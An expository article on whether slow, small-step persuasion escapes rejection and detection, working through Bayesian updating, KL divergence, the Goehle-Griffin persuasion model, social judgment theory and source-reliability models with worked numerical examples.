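# Gradual belief change and observer thresholds: whether slow, small-step persuasion escapes rejection and detection

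## What a belief update is and what it means to reject one

Gradual belief change is a shift in someone's opinion that happens through many small steps instead of one large one. Some writers on persuasion think the size of the steps itself affects whether people accept them. On this view, people expect to learn at a certain rate, so they distrust anything that would change their beliefs faster and accept smaller changes. If so, a patient persuader could change someone's opinion a great deal through small steps, perhaps without anyone noticing.

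*Free Entropy Minimizing Persuasion in a Predictor-Corrector Dynamic* (Goehle and Griffin, 2023), a mathematical model of persuasion, suggests that people become suspicious when information arrives faster than they expect. A related view is that people who hear something far from what they already believe conclude that the speaker is unreliable. By contrast, others hold that large messages, packed with information, persuade most. Some also hold that slow change leaves a trace in the record, for instance in belief movement, the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability over time.

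Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle whether the first view is right, which would deliver the same total evidence at different speeds and find the speed at which suspicion sets in. The existing evidence is indirect, so it helps to be exact about what a step is and how large it is.

### Beliefs on a scale where evidence adds up

Researchers usually start by treating a belief as a probability. The receiver is the person whose beliefs a message may change, and her belief distribution is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world. Suppose the question is whether a proposed bypass will cut traffic in her town. There are only two states, so the probability she gives to the bypass cutting traffic is enough to describe her belief. At 50%, she has no idea whether it will.

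Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 95% is odds of 19. To update, the receiver multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real figures. A randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with about 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten and raises the probability to 8.2%. The same factor would raise a 50% belief to 91%.

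Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Good writes the result in *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

Suppose the receiver's belief about the bypass moves from 50% to 95%. Her log-odds start at 0 and end at ln 19, about 2.94, so she needs 2.94 nats of evidence. One very strong traffic study could supply all of it, and so could nine weak ones, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.39 (0.33 nats). With the weak studies, her belief goes from 50% to 58%, 66%, 73%, 79%, 84%, 88%, 91%, 93% and finally 95%.

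Equal steps in evidence do not produce equal steps in percentage points. The first study moves her belief by eight points and the last by fewer than two. Going from 50% to 55% takes 0.20 nats of evidence, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. Good likewise objects to measuring support by differences in probability. A gain of 1/4 takes a belief from 1/2 to 3/4 or from 3/4 to certainty, but from 0.9 it would give an impossible probability of 1.15.

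The evidence adds up to 2.94 nats however the persuader divides it, but only if the nine studies are independent of one another, both assuming the bypass will work and assuming it won't. Nine newspaper reports of a single study would not meet this condition.

The receiver's update rule must also lead to the same final belief whether the evidence arrives whole or in pieces. Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, calls such a rule divisible. Bayes' rule is divisible, but some reasonable-looking rules are not. In one that Cripps takes from Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, a cautious receiver moves only part of the way towards the belief that Bayes' rule gives. If she always moves half way, the one strong study takes her from 50% to 72.5%, while the nine weak ones take her to about 81%. This is because halving the large step in probability discards about two thirds of the evidence behind it, while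 halving a small step discards only about half. Small steps can therefore persuade more even when the receiver is not suspicious, so an experiment that finds them more persuasive has not necessarily found a threshold.

### How large is an update?

Log-odds measure the evidence behind a change. The size of the change itself needs another measure, and the common choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which says how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each state, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, then average these using the new probabilities as weights. For the single jump to 95% this gives

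0.95 × ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.49 nats.

The order matters, since measuring the old belief relative to the new gives 0.83 nats instead. Comparing the new belief to the old suits an update because it measures how badly the receiver's former view would have served her, judged by her present view.

Evidence and KL divergence are measured in the same unit. If observations come from one distribution and a person is trying to tell it apart from another, the KL divergence between the two is the average evidence per observation. *Weight of Evidence* treats KL divergence as expected weight of evidence, and *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes it as the rate at which log-evidence for the true distribution accumulates.

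But the KL divergences of successive updates do not add up to the KL divergence of the whole change. In the nine-step version, the first step is about 0.013 nats and the last about 0.003. All nine total 0.07 nats, roughly a seventh of the figure for the single jump. Using more steps shrinks the total further, to about 0.66/n nats for a large number n of equal steps. This gives slow persuasion its mathematical appeal. If a receiver's alarm tracks the KL divergence of each step, a persuader can make the alarm as small as they like by using enough steps. The persuader still has to supply the same 2.94 nats of evidence in total.

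Whether alarm tracks KL divergence is an empirical question. The neuroscientists Itti and Baldi call the KL divergence between prior and posterior beliefs "Bayesian surprise". As *Novelty or Surprise?* explains, they gave it a unit, the "wow", for a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, some researchers instead call this quantity "model updating" and reserve "surprise" for observations that were improbable beforehand. The two measures are associated with different electrical responses in the brain.

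An unpredictable observation doesn't always change beliefs. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells Itti and Baldi's example of television static. No one could predict the pattern in each frame, but once a viewer has worked out that there is no signal, further frames don't change her beliefs.

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count eighteen definitions of surprise. They begin with someone who expects sun because of the forecast, then opens the curtains and sees snow. This person might be surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because the forecast now deserves less trust. A persuasive message can likewise change both what someone believes about the bypass and how much they trust whoever wrote the traffic study. A KL divergence computed only over beliefs about the bypass misses the change in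 trust.

### Accepting and rejecting

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied how far people's updates depart from Bayes' rule. In the working-paper version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) put the departure into a single weight, w:

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × evidence.

At w = 1 the receiver follows Bayes' rule. Between 0 and 1 she discounts the message, at 0 she ignores it, and below 0 she moves away from its claim. She rejects a message when w is close to zero or negative, and above that she accepts it to a greater or lesser degree. If w is the same for every message, splitting the evidence makes no difference. A receiver with a constant w of one half, for example, ends at 81% whether or not the evidence is split. An information-rate threshold, a speed of belief change above which the receiver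 becomes suspicious, means that w falls when belief would otherwise move too fast.

Augenblick and colleagues found that w depends on the size of the step. In their basic experiment, 500 people saw a card drawn from one of two equally likely decks and stated the probability that it came from each. The mix of suits varied, so the correct answer could be anywhere from barely above 50% to about 95%. People overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. They treated the very weakest cards as twice as informative as they were, and overreaction gave way to underreaction where the correct answer was about 64%. On the curve that the working paper fits to these answers, w is about 0.68 for a single card worth 2.94 nats, which leaves the person at 88% instead of 95%. For a card worth a ninth as much, w is about 1.15.

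The curve describes a single card and a person starting from 50%, so it doesn't show that nine weak cards would move someone past 95%. The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that they would, because people gave three cards shown together less weight than one card carrying the same total evidence. (They always saw the single cards first, so the order may explain some of this.) Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, likewise argue that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event combine into strong evidence for it. The published version of the card study also raises the possibility that people outside the laboratory ignore very weak information, in which case a persuader who relied on it would fail.

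These results are only indirect evidence about the threshold. The experiment is one of the few that vary step size cleanly, but the participants knew the deck's composition and no one was trying to persuade them, so the w of 0.68 they gave a strong card didn't reflect distrust. Augenblick and colleagues think people know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they guess a moderate amount. A low w alone is therefore poor evidence of suspicion.

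### Three things the word "gradual" runs together

A change can be gradual because the steps are small, because the intervals between them are long, or because the persuader repeats the message many times. The receiver might read nine weak traffic studies in ten minutes, so that the steps are small but the pace is fast. She might read one strong study and then nothing more for a year. Or she might hear one weak study nine times, in which case the repeats carry no new evidence and a receiver who followed Bayes' rule would stop at 58%.

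Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, model someone who decides when to pay for another look at an unfolding situation. The decision-maker trades off two separate quantities, the time until the next look and the shift in belief that the look produces. A threshold on the rate of information depends on both, since the same 0.33-nat step is much faster over a minute than over a month. Repetition also affects how people react to an update. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* reports that the KL size of an update correlates with people's surprise at something new, and that the surprise fades as they encounter the same thing again. A persuader might benefit from that familiarity without making any step smaller.

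Honest teaching also changes beliefs gradually. A good course on evolution takes months and moves its students a little at a time, partly so that they can check each piece before the next. Gradual change alone therefore does not show manipulation. One would have to examine whether the evidence was sound and whether the persuader was hiding something about how they chose it.

### Acceptance, noticing and detection

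Acceptance concerns how much weight a receiver gives a message. Noticing is her awareness that her own belief has changed. Detection is a monitor's discovery of that change, where a monitor is anyone or anything other than the receiver that watches for belief change. Goehle and Griffin conflate acceptance and noticing when they move from suspicion of fast information to steps too small for the person to notice.

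A belief change can escape rejection without escaping detection. A student can accept what a course teaches and know that she has changed her mind. Someone else might accept the messages about the bypass, reach 95% without noticing the change, and sincerely report having thought so all along. A monitor who kept her monthly answers would see the whole climb from 50%, however small the steps, but one with only the last two answers, 93% and 95%, would see almost no change.

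A rule of thumb from wartime codebreaking gives a rough idea of how small a step must be for the receiver herself to miss it. Alan Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten of which multiply the odds by ten. Good (1979), Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, wrote in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. The move from 50 to 95% takes 12.8 decibans, so each of the nine steps is worth 1.4 and ought to be just perceptible. Getting each step below one deciban would take thirteen steps, and below half a deciban, twenty-six.

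This is Good's judgement as someone who deliberately weighed evidence for a living, and he cites no experiment for it. It also concerns whether a person can feel the force of a single piece of evidence. A receiver could miss all twenty-six nudges and still notice the total change if she remembered what she thought of the bypass in the spring.

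## The view that people distrust information arriving faster than they expect

Goehle and Griffin, of Pennsylvania State University's Applied Research Laboratory, treat persuasion as a steering problem. A persuader chooses what evidence a receiver sees, aiming to move her from one belief distribution to another by a deadline. Many routes lead to the same final belief. Goehle and Griffin look for the route on which the evidence causes the least total surprise, assuming the receiver will resist it least.

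The assumption comes from research on misinformation, where people accept a claim more readily if it is familiar or fits what they already think. This notion of fit is vague, and the model is an attempt to quantify it.

### Expected and unexpected change

In the model, a belief changes for two reasons. The receiver expects some change before any evidence arrives, and the evidence then corrects her expectation. If θ stands for the numbers that describe her belief distribution, then

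rate of change of θ = φ + χ,

where φ is the prediction and χ is the correction. Suppose she watches a car pass behind a hedge. Her belief about where the car is moves along the road even while she can't see it, which is prediction. If the car comes out sooner than she expected, her belief jumps forward, which is correction. The persuader controls only the correction.

Goehle and Griffin first measure the surprise of the whole change, including the part the receiver predicted, and then argue that this measure counts too much. It would include the full distance the car travelled behind the hedge, although the receiver moved her belief that far by herself and found nothing odd in it. Their modified measure counts only χ, so expected change adds no surprise, and persuasion causes the least surprise when the receiver is already drifting towards the belief the persuader wants.

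This discount covers only changes the receiver expects, such as the movement of a car. If she follows Bayes' rule, she can't expect her own probability for a fixed claim to rise. If she thought tomorrow's evidence would on average take her from 50% to 60% confidence that the bypass will cut traffic, she should already be at 60%. For a claim like that φ is zero, so the whole move from 50% to 95% counts against the persuader.

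The prediction term φ also omits the expected rate of learning, which the view needs, because φ represents change in a particular direction rather than an amount. A student on the first day of a course may expect to learn a great deal without knowing which way her opinions will go. Her φ is zero, as it would be if she expected to learn nothing, so everything she learns counts as unexpected in the model.

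### How far apart are two beliefs?

To add up surprise along a route, one needs a way to measure the length of very small changes in belief. Goehle and Griffin use the Fisher-Rao metric. For a distribution p(x|θ), its components are

g_jk(θ) = average over x of (∂ log p/∂θ_j) × (∂ log p/∂θ_k),

so a small change to θ is long if it alters the log-probabilities a lot. For a claim that is either true or false there is only one component, and a small change dp in the probability p has length dp/√(p(1−p)). A single percentage point is 0.020 long at 50% and 0.046 long at 95%.

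The metric connects to surprise because the KL divergence of a small step is approximately half the square of the step's length. The Fisher-Rao distance between two beliefs is the sum of the lengths of all the small steps between them. For probabilities p₁ and p₂, this distance is |2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁|, which is about 1.12 from 50% to 95%.

The Fisher-Rao distance between two beliefs doesn't measure the evidence needed to move from one to the other. Going from 50% to complete certainty would take unlimited evidence, but the distance is only π/2, or about 1.57. The distance from 95% to 100% is about 0.45.

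The statistician Chentsov proved that the Fisher-Rao metric is the only one, apart from a choice of scale, that stays the same when someone summarises data without losing any information about θ. That is a good reason to use it in statistics, but it doesn't show that people's suspicion depends on the same distance. In *A Transport-Based Geometry of Belief-Cost*, Caraffa (2026) argues that Fisher-Rao distance measures how easily one can tell two beliefs apart, not the cost of revising a belief. Caraffa's alternative builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least work.

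For bell-shaped beliefs, the two metrics differ only slightly. When Caraffa's baseline cost is zero, both treat changes in the mean the same way, up to a choice of units, but the Fisher-Rao metric gives twice as much weight to squared changes in spread. Caraffa's metric covers only beliefs about continuous quantities, so it does not directly apply to a yes-or-no question like the one about the bypass. It also rests on assumptions about cost that Caraffa admits an informed reader could reject, and nobody has tested either metric against how people react.

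### Why slower routes carry less surprise

Speed, in this model, is Fisher-Rao distance per unit of time. The quantity the persuader wants to keep small is the action, a term from physics, which is half the squared speed added up over the whole route:

A = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt.

The modified action has the same form but counts only the speed that comes from the correction.

Because the speed is squared, bursts are expensive, and the cheapest way to cover a route by a given deadline is to move at constant speed. If the route has length L and takes time T, the speed is L/T and

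A = ½ × (L/T)² × T = L²/(2T).

Doubling the time therefore halves the action. Moving the receiver from 50% to 95% has an action of 0.63 over one week and 0.063 over ten weeks.

A similar calculation works for separate steps. Each of n equal steps has length L/n and a KL divergence of about L²/(2n²), so the total is about L²/(2n). This formula is accurate only for small steps. For nine steps, the total is about 0.07 nats, much the same as for the nine traffic studies. Steps of equal length require different amounts of evidence. The receiver's belief rises to 56%, 62%, 68%, 74%, 79%, 84%, 88%, 92% and 95%, and the last step requires about twice as much evidence as the first, 0.51 nats against 0.25.

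Unlike the summed KL divergence, which depends on the number of steps, the action depends on how long the persuasion takes. Nine equal steps have the same summed divergence over nine days as over nine months, but the action is about thirty times higher over nine days. Goehle and Griffin use the action when they discuss suspicion, and the KL divergence of a single step when they discuss whether the receiver notices anything. On their account, someone who sent many tiny messages in one afternoon might escape notice at each step and still arouse suspicion.

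### Tracking something that moves

The main worked example is the Kalman-Bucy filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy sightings. The receiver's belief about the object's position is a bell curve with mean μ and variance s. She expects the object to move at speed u, and without sightings her variance grows at rate q. A sighting puts the object at z, with an error variance of r. Her belief then follows two equations:

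rate of change of μ = u + (s/r)(z − μ)

rate of change of s = q − s²/r.

The terms u and q form the prediction, and the rest form the correction. A sighting changes her estimate more when she is unsure of the position (large s) or the sighting is precise (small r). The persuader chooses z and r, and so controls both what she sees and how accurate she thinks it is.

Goehle and Griffin ask how to move her mean from 0 to 1 in one unit of time, with a variance of 0.1 at the beginning and the end. They first suppose that her expectations match this goal (u = 1 and q = 1). Left alone, she would reach a mean of 1, but her variance would grow to 1.1. The persuader only has to restore her confidence, using sightings that put the object exactly where she expects it. On the route with the smallest modified action, her variance rises from 0.1 to about 0.38, then falls back to 0.1.

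The route with the smallest unmodified action is the same whatever the receiver expects. It also takes her through a period of doubt, in which her variance peaks at 0.225. Doubt shortens the route because a given shift in the mean surprises her less when she is less confident. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 would have a Fisher-Rao length of 3.16 if her variance stayed at 0.1, compared with 2.72 on this route.

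In the other version, her expectations oppose the goal, with u = −0.5 and q = 9.5. She expects the object to move backwards, so the persuader has to shift her mean by 1.5 from where she thought it would be. The best route under the modified action starts with far-off, imprecise sightings, which make her less certain, and moves on to precise ones later. The unmodified action leads to precise sightings that push her along its fixed route, a method Goehle and Griffin liken to brute force.

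The effect of opposition is hard to isolate from these two cases because q changed as well as u. Goehle and Griffin raised q because their numerical methods ran into trouble below about 8.8. A receiver with q = 9.5 has very little faith in her own forecast, so she is easy to persuade even though she expects the opposite of what the persuader wants.

A strong prior, in this example, means a small q. The receiver trusts her forecast, and her uncertainty grows slowly. Sightings can only make her more certain, since −s²/r is never positive, so any increase in doubt has to come from q. The unmodified route needs her variance to grow by as much as 0.33 per unit of time. At q = 0.1 it can't grow that fast, and the equations call for sightings with a negative error variance, which is impossible. If the persuader takes the same route more slowly, the growth it requires falls in proportion, and q =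 0.1 is enough once the journey takes about 3.3 units of time. Strong priors therefore lengthen this kind of persuasion because doubt takes longer to build. (The limit is specific to the route, as the modified action still has a solution at q = 0.1 with the original deadline.)

The delay has nothing to do with suspicion. The receiver never wonders why someone is showing her these sightings.

### Choosing between options

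Goehle and Griffin also apply the model to a choice between options, using the Boltzmann or "softmax" distribution, in which the log-odds between two options depend on the difference in the evidence for them. With two options and no prediction, the best route from 50% is

p(t) = sin²(π/4 + Lt/(2T)).

The receiver's probability changes fastest near 50% and slows as she approaches certainty, but the persuader has to supply evidence at an increasing rate. To bring her to 95% in one unit of time, that rate has to rise from 2.2 nats per unit of time at the start to 5.1 at the end.

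Prediction can enter this example through the evidence. The receiver may forget some of it, or confirmation bias may make what she has already accepted count for more over time. Under the modified action, the persuader uses the bias and supplies less evidence. Under the unmodified action, the persuader has to keep her on the fixed route, which in one simulation meant supplying opposing evidence to slow her down.

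A final example combines the two kinds of belief. The receiver tracks two objects and decides which is real, giving more credence to the one whose position she knows more precisely. The persuader can therefore make one seem more likely to be real by leaving her unsure where the other is. With final variances of 0.1 and 0.5, she gives the object with the smaller variance an 83% probability of being real. Her probability seems to change faster as she becomes more certain, the reverse of the simpler case. Goehle and Griffin call this unintuitive and suspect that it results from how they weighted the two kinds of belief. The advice to slow down near certainty may not hold in more complicated models.

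### Where is the threshold?

Goehle and Griffin discuss the information-rate threshold in a single paragraph, after completing the general model. They write that people "often have a threshold for the rate at which they expect to gain information". A receiver is likely to be suspicious of evidence that makes the modified action large, and may not notice a step with a small enough KL divergence. By minimising the modified action, a persuader can "notionally" change the receiver's belief slowly enough that she is less likely to reject the persuasion.

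No equation in the paper contains this threshold. The receiver in the Kalman example applies the same rule to every sighting, however fast it would move her, and she believes whatever error variance the persuader attaches to it. A reckless persuader reaches the target just as a careful one does, but with a larger action. The model can't show whether slow persuasion succeeds where fast persuasion fails, because no receiver in it ever rejects anything.

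Escudé and Sinander's *Slow persuasion* (2023) studies a sender who can reveal information only gradually. An earlier version, *Strategic Research Funding* (2019), makes the speed limit explicit by having the sender choose a flow of research λ that can never exceed 1. But this limits how fast anyone can produce information, and the receiver would accept more. The limit also handicaps the sender, who ends up providing less information than they would without it.

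The threshold could take a similar form. Let c be the fastest the receiver will allow her belief to move, in Fisher-Rao distance per week. Persuading her that the bypass will work then takes at least L/c weeks. If c were 0.1, going from 50% to 95% would take at least eleven weeks, and an attempt to do it in five would fail. An experimenter could test this, for instance by checking whether the minimum time grows in proportion to the distance.

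Minimising the action also differs from staying below a speed limit, because the action is a total. Moving someone from 50% to 61% in just under three days has the same action as moving her from 50% to 95% in ten weeks, but is five times as fast. The difference doesn't matter if she expects no change and the deadline is fixed, because constant speed then gives both the smallest action and the lowest top speed.

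Once she does expect change, the two aims can conflict. In the Kalman example where the receiver's expectations agree with the goal, the speed of correction on the supposedly optimal route starts at about 0.25 and rises to about 14 at the end to restore her confidence by the deadline. If the persuader instead sent steady sightings that kept her variance at 0.1, the speed would stay at about 7, although the modified action would be roughly three times as large. A receiver whose limit was 10 would accept the steady sightings but reject the optimal ones.

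The small totals for slow persuasion depend on which beliefs an imagined observer compares, and how often. Goehle and Griffin interpret the action by supposing that an observer samples the changing belief at regular intervals and compares each sample with the previous one. Sampling ten times as often cuts the total to about a tenth for the same change of mind. An observer who compared only the final belief with the original would get the same figure however often the belief was sampled.

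The evidence that fast change causes suspicion is thin too. The paper's only citation for it is Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, which reviews factors such as familiarity, trust in sources and emotion, but not how fast beliefs change. The paper cites no source for the claim that small steps escape notice.

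### Other reasons to go slowly

In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) use nearly the same formula to make a different argument for gradual change. In thermodynamics, a physical system that passes through K intermediate stages produces at least L²/(2K) of entropy, where L is the length of the path, so a process with more stages can produce less. They suggest that brains face a similar trade-off, and hypothesise that gradual changes of mind are usually easier to sustain.

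If people resist rapid change because it is hard work, they should resist it even from a source they trust completely. If they resist it out of suspicion, trust in the source should make a large difference. An experiment that found resistance to fast change would have to separate these explanations before it counted as evidence for a threshold.

Hyland and Albarracin also model a single update, in which the receiver balances how well a new belief explains the evidence, and how much she would like to hold it, against a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from her old belief. If she cares only about explaining the evidence, small steps don't make her easier to persuade, even though their KL divergences are so small. Her best compromise is to give all evidence the same weight w, so splitting the evidence makes no difference. If she also has a favourite conclusion, each update gives her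 another push towards it, whatever the evidence. The penalty is larger for a fast change, but it doesn't make that change less persuasive.

Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, note that a sender gains nothing by spreading information over several messages if the receiver follows Bayes' rule, because one suitably designed message can produce the same beliefs with the same probabilities. The Kalman-Bucy filter applies Bayes' rule, so any advantage for slow persuasion in that example must come from the threshold that the equations leave out.

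The sender can gain with other receivers. Suppose that Cripps's cautious receiver, who always moves half way, will vote for the bypass only if she is at least 95% sure it will work. Conclusive proof takes her from 50% to 75%, and no single message can take her further. If the sender repeats the proof, she goes to 88%, then 94%, then 97%, and votes for the bypass. The sender wins by repeating the strongest message available rather than by taking small steps.

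### What later papers did with the model

Goehle and Griffin returned to their model in *Dynamics of An Information Theoretic Analog of Two Masses on a Spring* (2024). In this version, an outside opinion pulls on the receiver's belief like a spring. The persuader can either move the outside opinion over time, which stands for presenting evidence, or place it at the target from the start and adjust the spring's stiffness, which stands for social pressure.

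Social pressure was more robust than evidence. For a move from 50% to 90%, the researchers found reasonable solutions with evidence only if the persuader had more than about 2.2 units of time, while social pressure worked with as little as 0.1. They suggest this might explain why social nudges seem to counter misinformation better than debunking does. However, they compared only how well two sets of equations behave, and didn't test either method on people.

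The spring is also an odd choice for anyone who believes in the threshold, because it pulls harder the further the outside opinion is from the receiver's own, and she never stops listening. When the deadline is short, the calculated solution is therefore to show her an opinion close to certainty, just when a suspicious receiver would be most likely to refuse it.

*Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics* (Waldhausen and Griffin, 2025) gave beliefs of this kind to simulated traders, whose opinions about an asset follow its price. Traders with enough buying power could move the price, and with it everyone else's beliefs, until a bubble formed. The simulated traders do not become suspicious when the price moves quickly. The original paper called for an empirical study of whether the Fisher-Rao metric captures what people find familiar, but nobody appears to have done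 one.

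## The view that a large jump discredits its source

People might also reject big steps because a large jump makes them doubt its source. Goehle and Griffin's model leaves this out, since its receivers never consider whether to trust the person supplying the evidence. When a message is far from what a receiver believes, either she is badly wrong or the source is, and the further away the message is, the more likely it seems that the source is at fault. A small step gives her little reason to doubt the source, so she accepts it. On this view, her response depends on the distance between what a message advocates and what she already believes, which psychologists call the message's discrepancy, and not on how fast messages arrive.

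### Latitudes of acceptance and rejection

The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed social judgment theory, an early theory of this kind, in the 1950s. It holds that people judge opinions by comparing them with their own position, much as they judge how heavy a weight is by comparing it with other weights. Sherif argues in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* that a single score describes an attitude badly, because two people with the same favourite position may differ in which other positions they will tolerate.

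The theory therefore divides the possible positions on an issue into three ranges. The latitude of acceptance contains the position a person likes best and any others she finds acceptable. The latitude of rejection contains the position she finds most objectionable and any others she objects to. The latitude of non-commitment contains the positions she neither accepts nor rejects.

In the month before the 1956 American presidential election, Sherif and his collaborators gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from the view that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the view that a Democratic one was. Students in the middle accepted as many statements as they rejected, while most of those towards either end rejected more than they accepted.

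According to the theory, people also misjudge how far a message is from their own view. If it falls close to a receiver's latitude of acceptance, she tends to see it as nearer to her own view than it is, which Sherif calls assimilation, and it is more likely to influence her. If it falls well outside, she sees it as further away than it is, which he calls contrast. The message irritates her, and she may become more set in her view. Sherif suspects that this explains "boomerang" effects, in which propaganda moves people away from the view it promotes.

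The width of the latitude of acceptance depends on involvement, meaning how closely the issue touches a person's sense of who she is. Involved people often hold extreme views, which makes it hard to separate involvement from extremity. Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues report several attempts to do so in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*. In one, ten committed Indian nationalists and ten less active Indian students sorted 50 statements about India. Both groups were favourable to their country, but the nationalists rejected an average of 30 statements and the less active students 15. The paper also describes research on a 1966 Senate race in Texas, where undecided voters who were politically active rejected about as many positions as people with extreme views.

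Another of these studies bears closely on the claim that distance discredits a source. Members of a left-wing and a conservative student group rated the credibility of ten politicians and marked where each one stood on three issues. On one issue, the flow of American gold abroad, the two groups held similar views, but the conservatives cared more about it. The typical conservative found three of the ten politicians credible, and the typical left-wing student found four. Conservatives also placed the politicians they distrusted 4.8 centimetres from themselves on a nine-centimetre scale, compared with 2.3 centimetres for the left-wing students. But the students already knew these politicians, so the distrust may have come first and made the politicians' views look distant.

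People were also harder to persuade on topics they cared about. The researchers gave 255 students short messages, which for about half of them argued moderately against their views. On two topics that few of the students cared about, the merits of General von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian, 45 to 50% changed their position, compared with 22 to 25% on two topics about men's and women's roles. These figures are what remained after subtracting the changes among students who had read something irrelevant. But the students had presumably thought less about Hindenburg, so uncertainty alone might have made them easier to persuade.

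A speed threshold alone gives no reason to expect assimilation, contrast or a boomerang. A receiver at her threshold should refuse to move any faster, but she has no reason to misjudge the speaker's position or move away from it.

### Inferring reliability from distance

Social judgment theory describes which messages people reject, but ordinary probabilistic reasoning can produce the same pattern. People often can't check whether a report is true. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a strategy of judging the source by how well its report fits what they already believe. Under this strategy, a person who is told that the Earth is flat should think this slightly more likely than before and trust the speaker less. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Collins, Hahn and colleagues as evidence that people do reason this way.

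Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, puts the idea into a formula. The receiver thinks the source probably knows something about the subject and will give a report near the truth, but may know nothing, in which case its report could be anything.

Suppose the receiver is estimating how much the bypass will cut traffic, in units of five percentage points. Her belief is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She puts the probability that the source is reliable at 0.7. A reliable source reports the truth plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. An unreliable source picks a number at random from a range 20 units wide, so the probability density of its report is 0.05 throughout that range.

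A reliable report can be far from her belief because she is wrong or because of noise. The two variances add up to 2, so the density of a reliable report at distance d is

f(d) = e^(−d²/4) / √(4π).

By Bayes' rule, her probability that the source is reliable after hearing the report is

r(d) = 0.7 f(d) / (0.7 f(d) + 0.3 × 0.05).

She would move halfway to the report if she knew the source was reliable, because the report's noise is as large as her own uncertainty, and she would not move at all if she knew the source was unreliable. Her belief therefore moves by r(d) × d/2. For a report at distance 3, f(d) is 0.0297 and r(d) is 0.0208/(0.0208 + 0.0150), or 0.58, so she moves 0.58 × 1.5 = 0.87 units.

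| Distance of report | f(d) | Probability that the source is reliable | Move if certainly reliable | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 |

At first a more distant report moves her further, because there is more ground to cover and she still mostly trusts the source. The effect is largest at a distance of about 2.6, where she moves 0.92. Beyond that, f(d) collapses while the density of a random report stays at 0.05, so her trust falls faster than the distance grows. (Martins's published formula leaves her own uncertainty out of the spread of reliable reports, which makes trust fall off sooner than in this exact calculation.)

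In this version, the receiver always moves at least slightly towards the report, so there can't be a boomerang effect. For a boomerang effect to occur, she would have to think that the source was lying in a particular direction.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture, with a number for how much the receiver trusts the source. It examines when behaviour that seems to break Bayes' rule could come from someone who follows the rule but doesn't fully trust the source. A receiver who seems to give strong evidence too little weight may therefore be reasoning correctly about a source they doubt.

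### How one step affects the next

A report at distance 1 raises the receiver's trust from 0.7 to 0.91. Suppose the same source then reports 4. On its own, that report would have taken her to 0.39. After the smaller one, it takes her from 0.46 to 0.88. (This assumes that the source is either reliable every time or unreliable every time, with fresh noise in each report.)

Starting small makes no difference to her final belief. If the source reports 4 first and 1 second, her belief goes to 0.39 and then to the same 0.88. She is judging the source's whole record, so the modest report supports the bolder one just as well when it comes second.

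Gradual persuasion can also fail when a listener judges a source by its whole record. Suppose the source reports 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Her belief rises to 0.46, 0.97, 1.47, 1.93 and 2.07, then falls to 0.48 after the sixth report. Her estimate averages all the reports, so it lags further behind each new one. Even if she assumes the source is reliable, the sixth report is 3.5 units above her best estimate. Her trust falls from 0.83 to 0.16, and she gives up most of what she had accepted.

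Repeating the extreme claim works better. Six reports of the value 6 move her estimate only to 0.22, but eight move it to 3.1 and nine to 4.9. This result assumes that an unreliable source would scatter its numbers across the whole range, which makes nine identical reports from such a source extremely unlikely. A receiver who expected a dishonest source to repeat itself would learn nothing from the repetition.

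These results reverse if the receiver doesn't keep track of who said what. Suppose she meets every report with the same trust of 0.7 and the same uncertainty, as she might if the reports seemed to come from different people. Nine reports of 6 then move her less than 0.05 in total, but seven reports, each 2.6 units ahead of her current belief, move her more than 6 units. Small steps have their greatest advantage under these conditions. If rejection depended on a speed threshold instead, memory of the source would not play this role.

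Martins simulated 10,000 people who were forgetful in this way. They exchanged opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with an initial trust of 0.7. When each person's uncertainty stayed at 0.02, the group ended up with seven separate opinions, because people who held different ones had stopped influencing each other. With uncertainty at 0.1, everyone came to agree.

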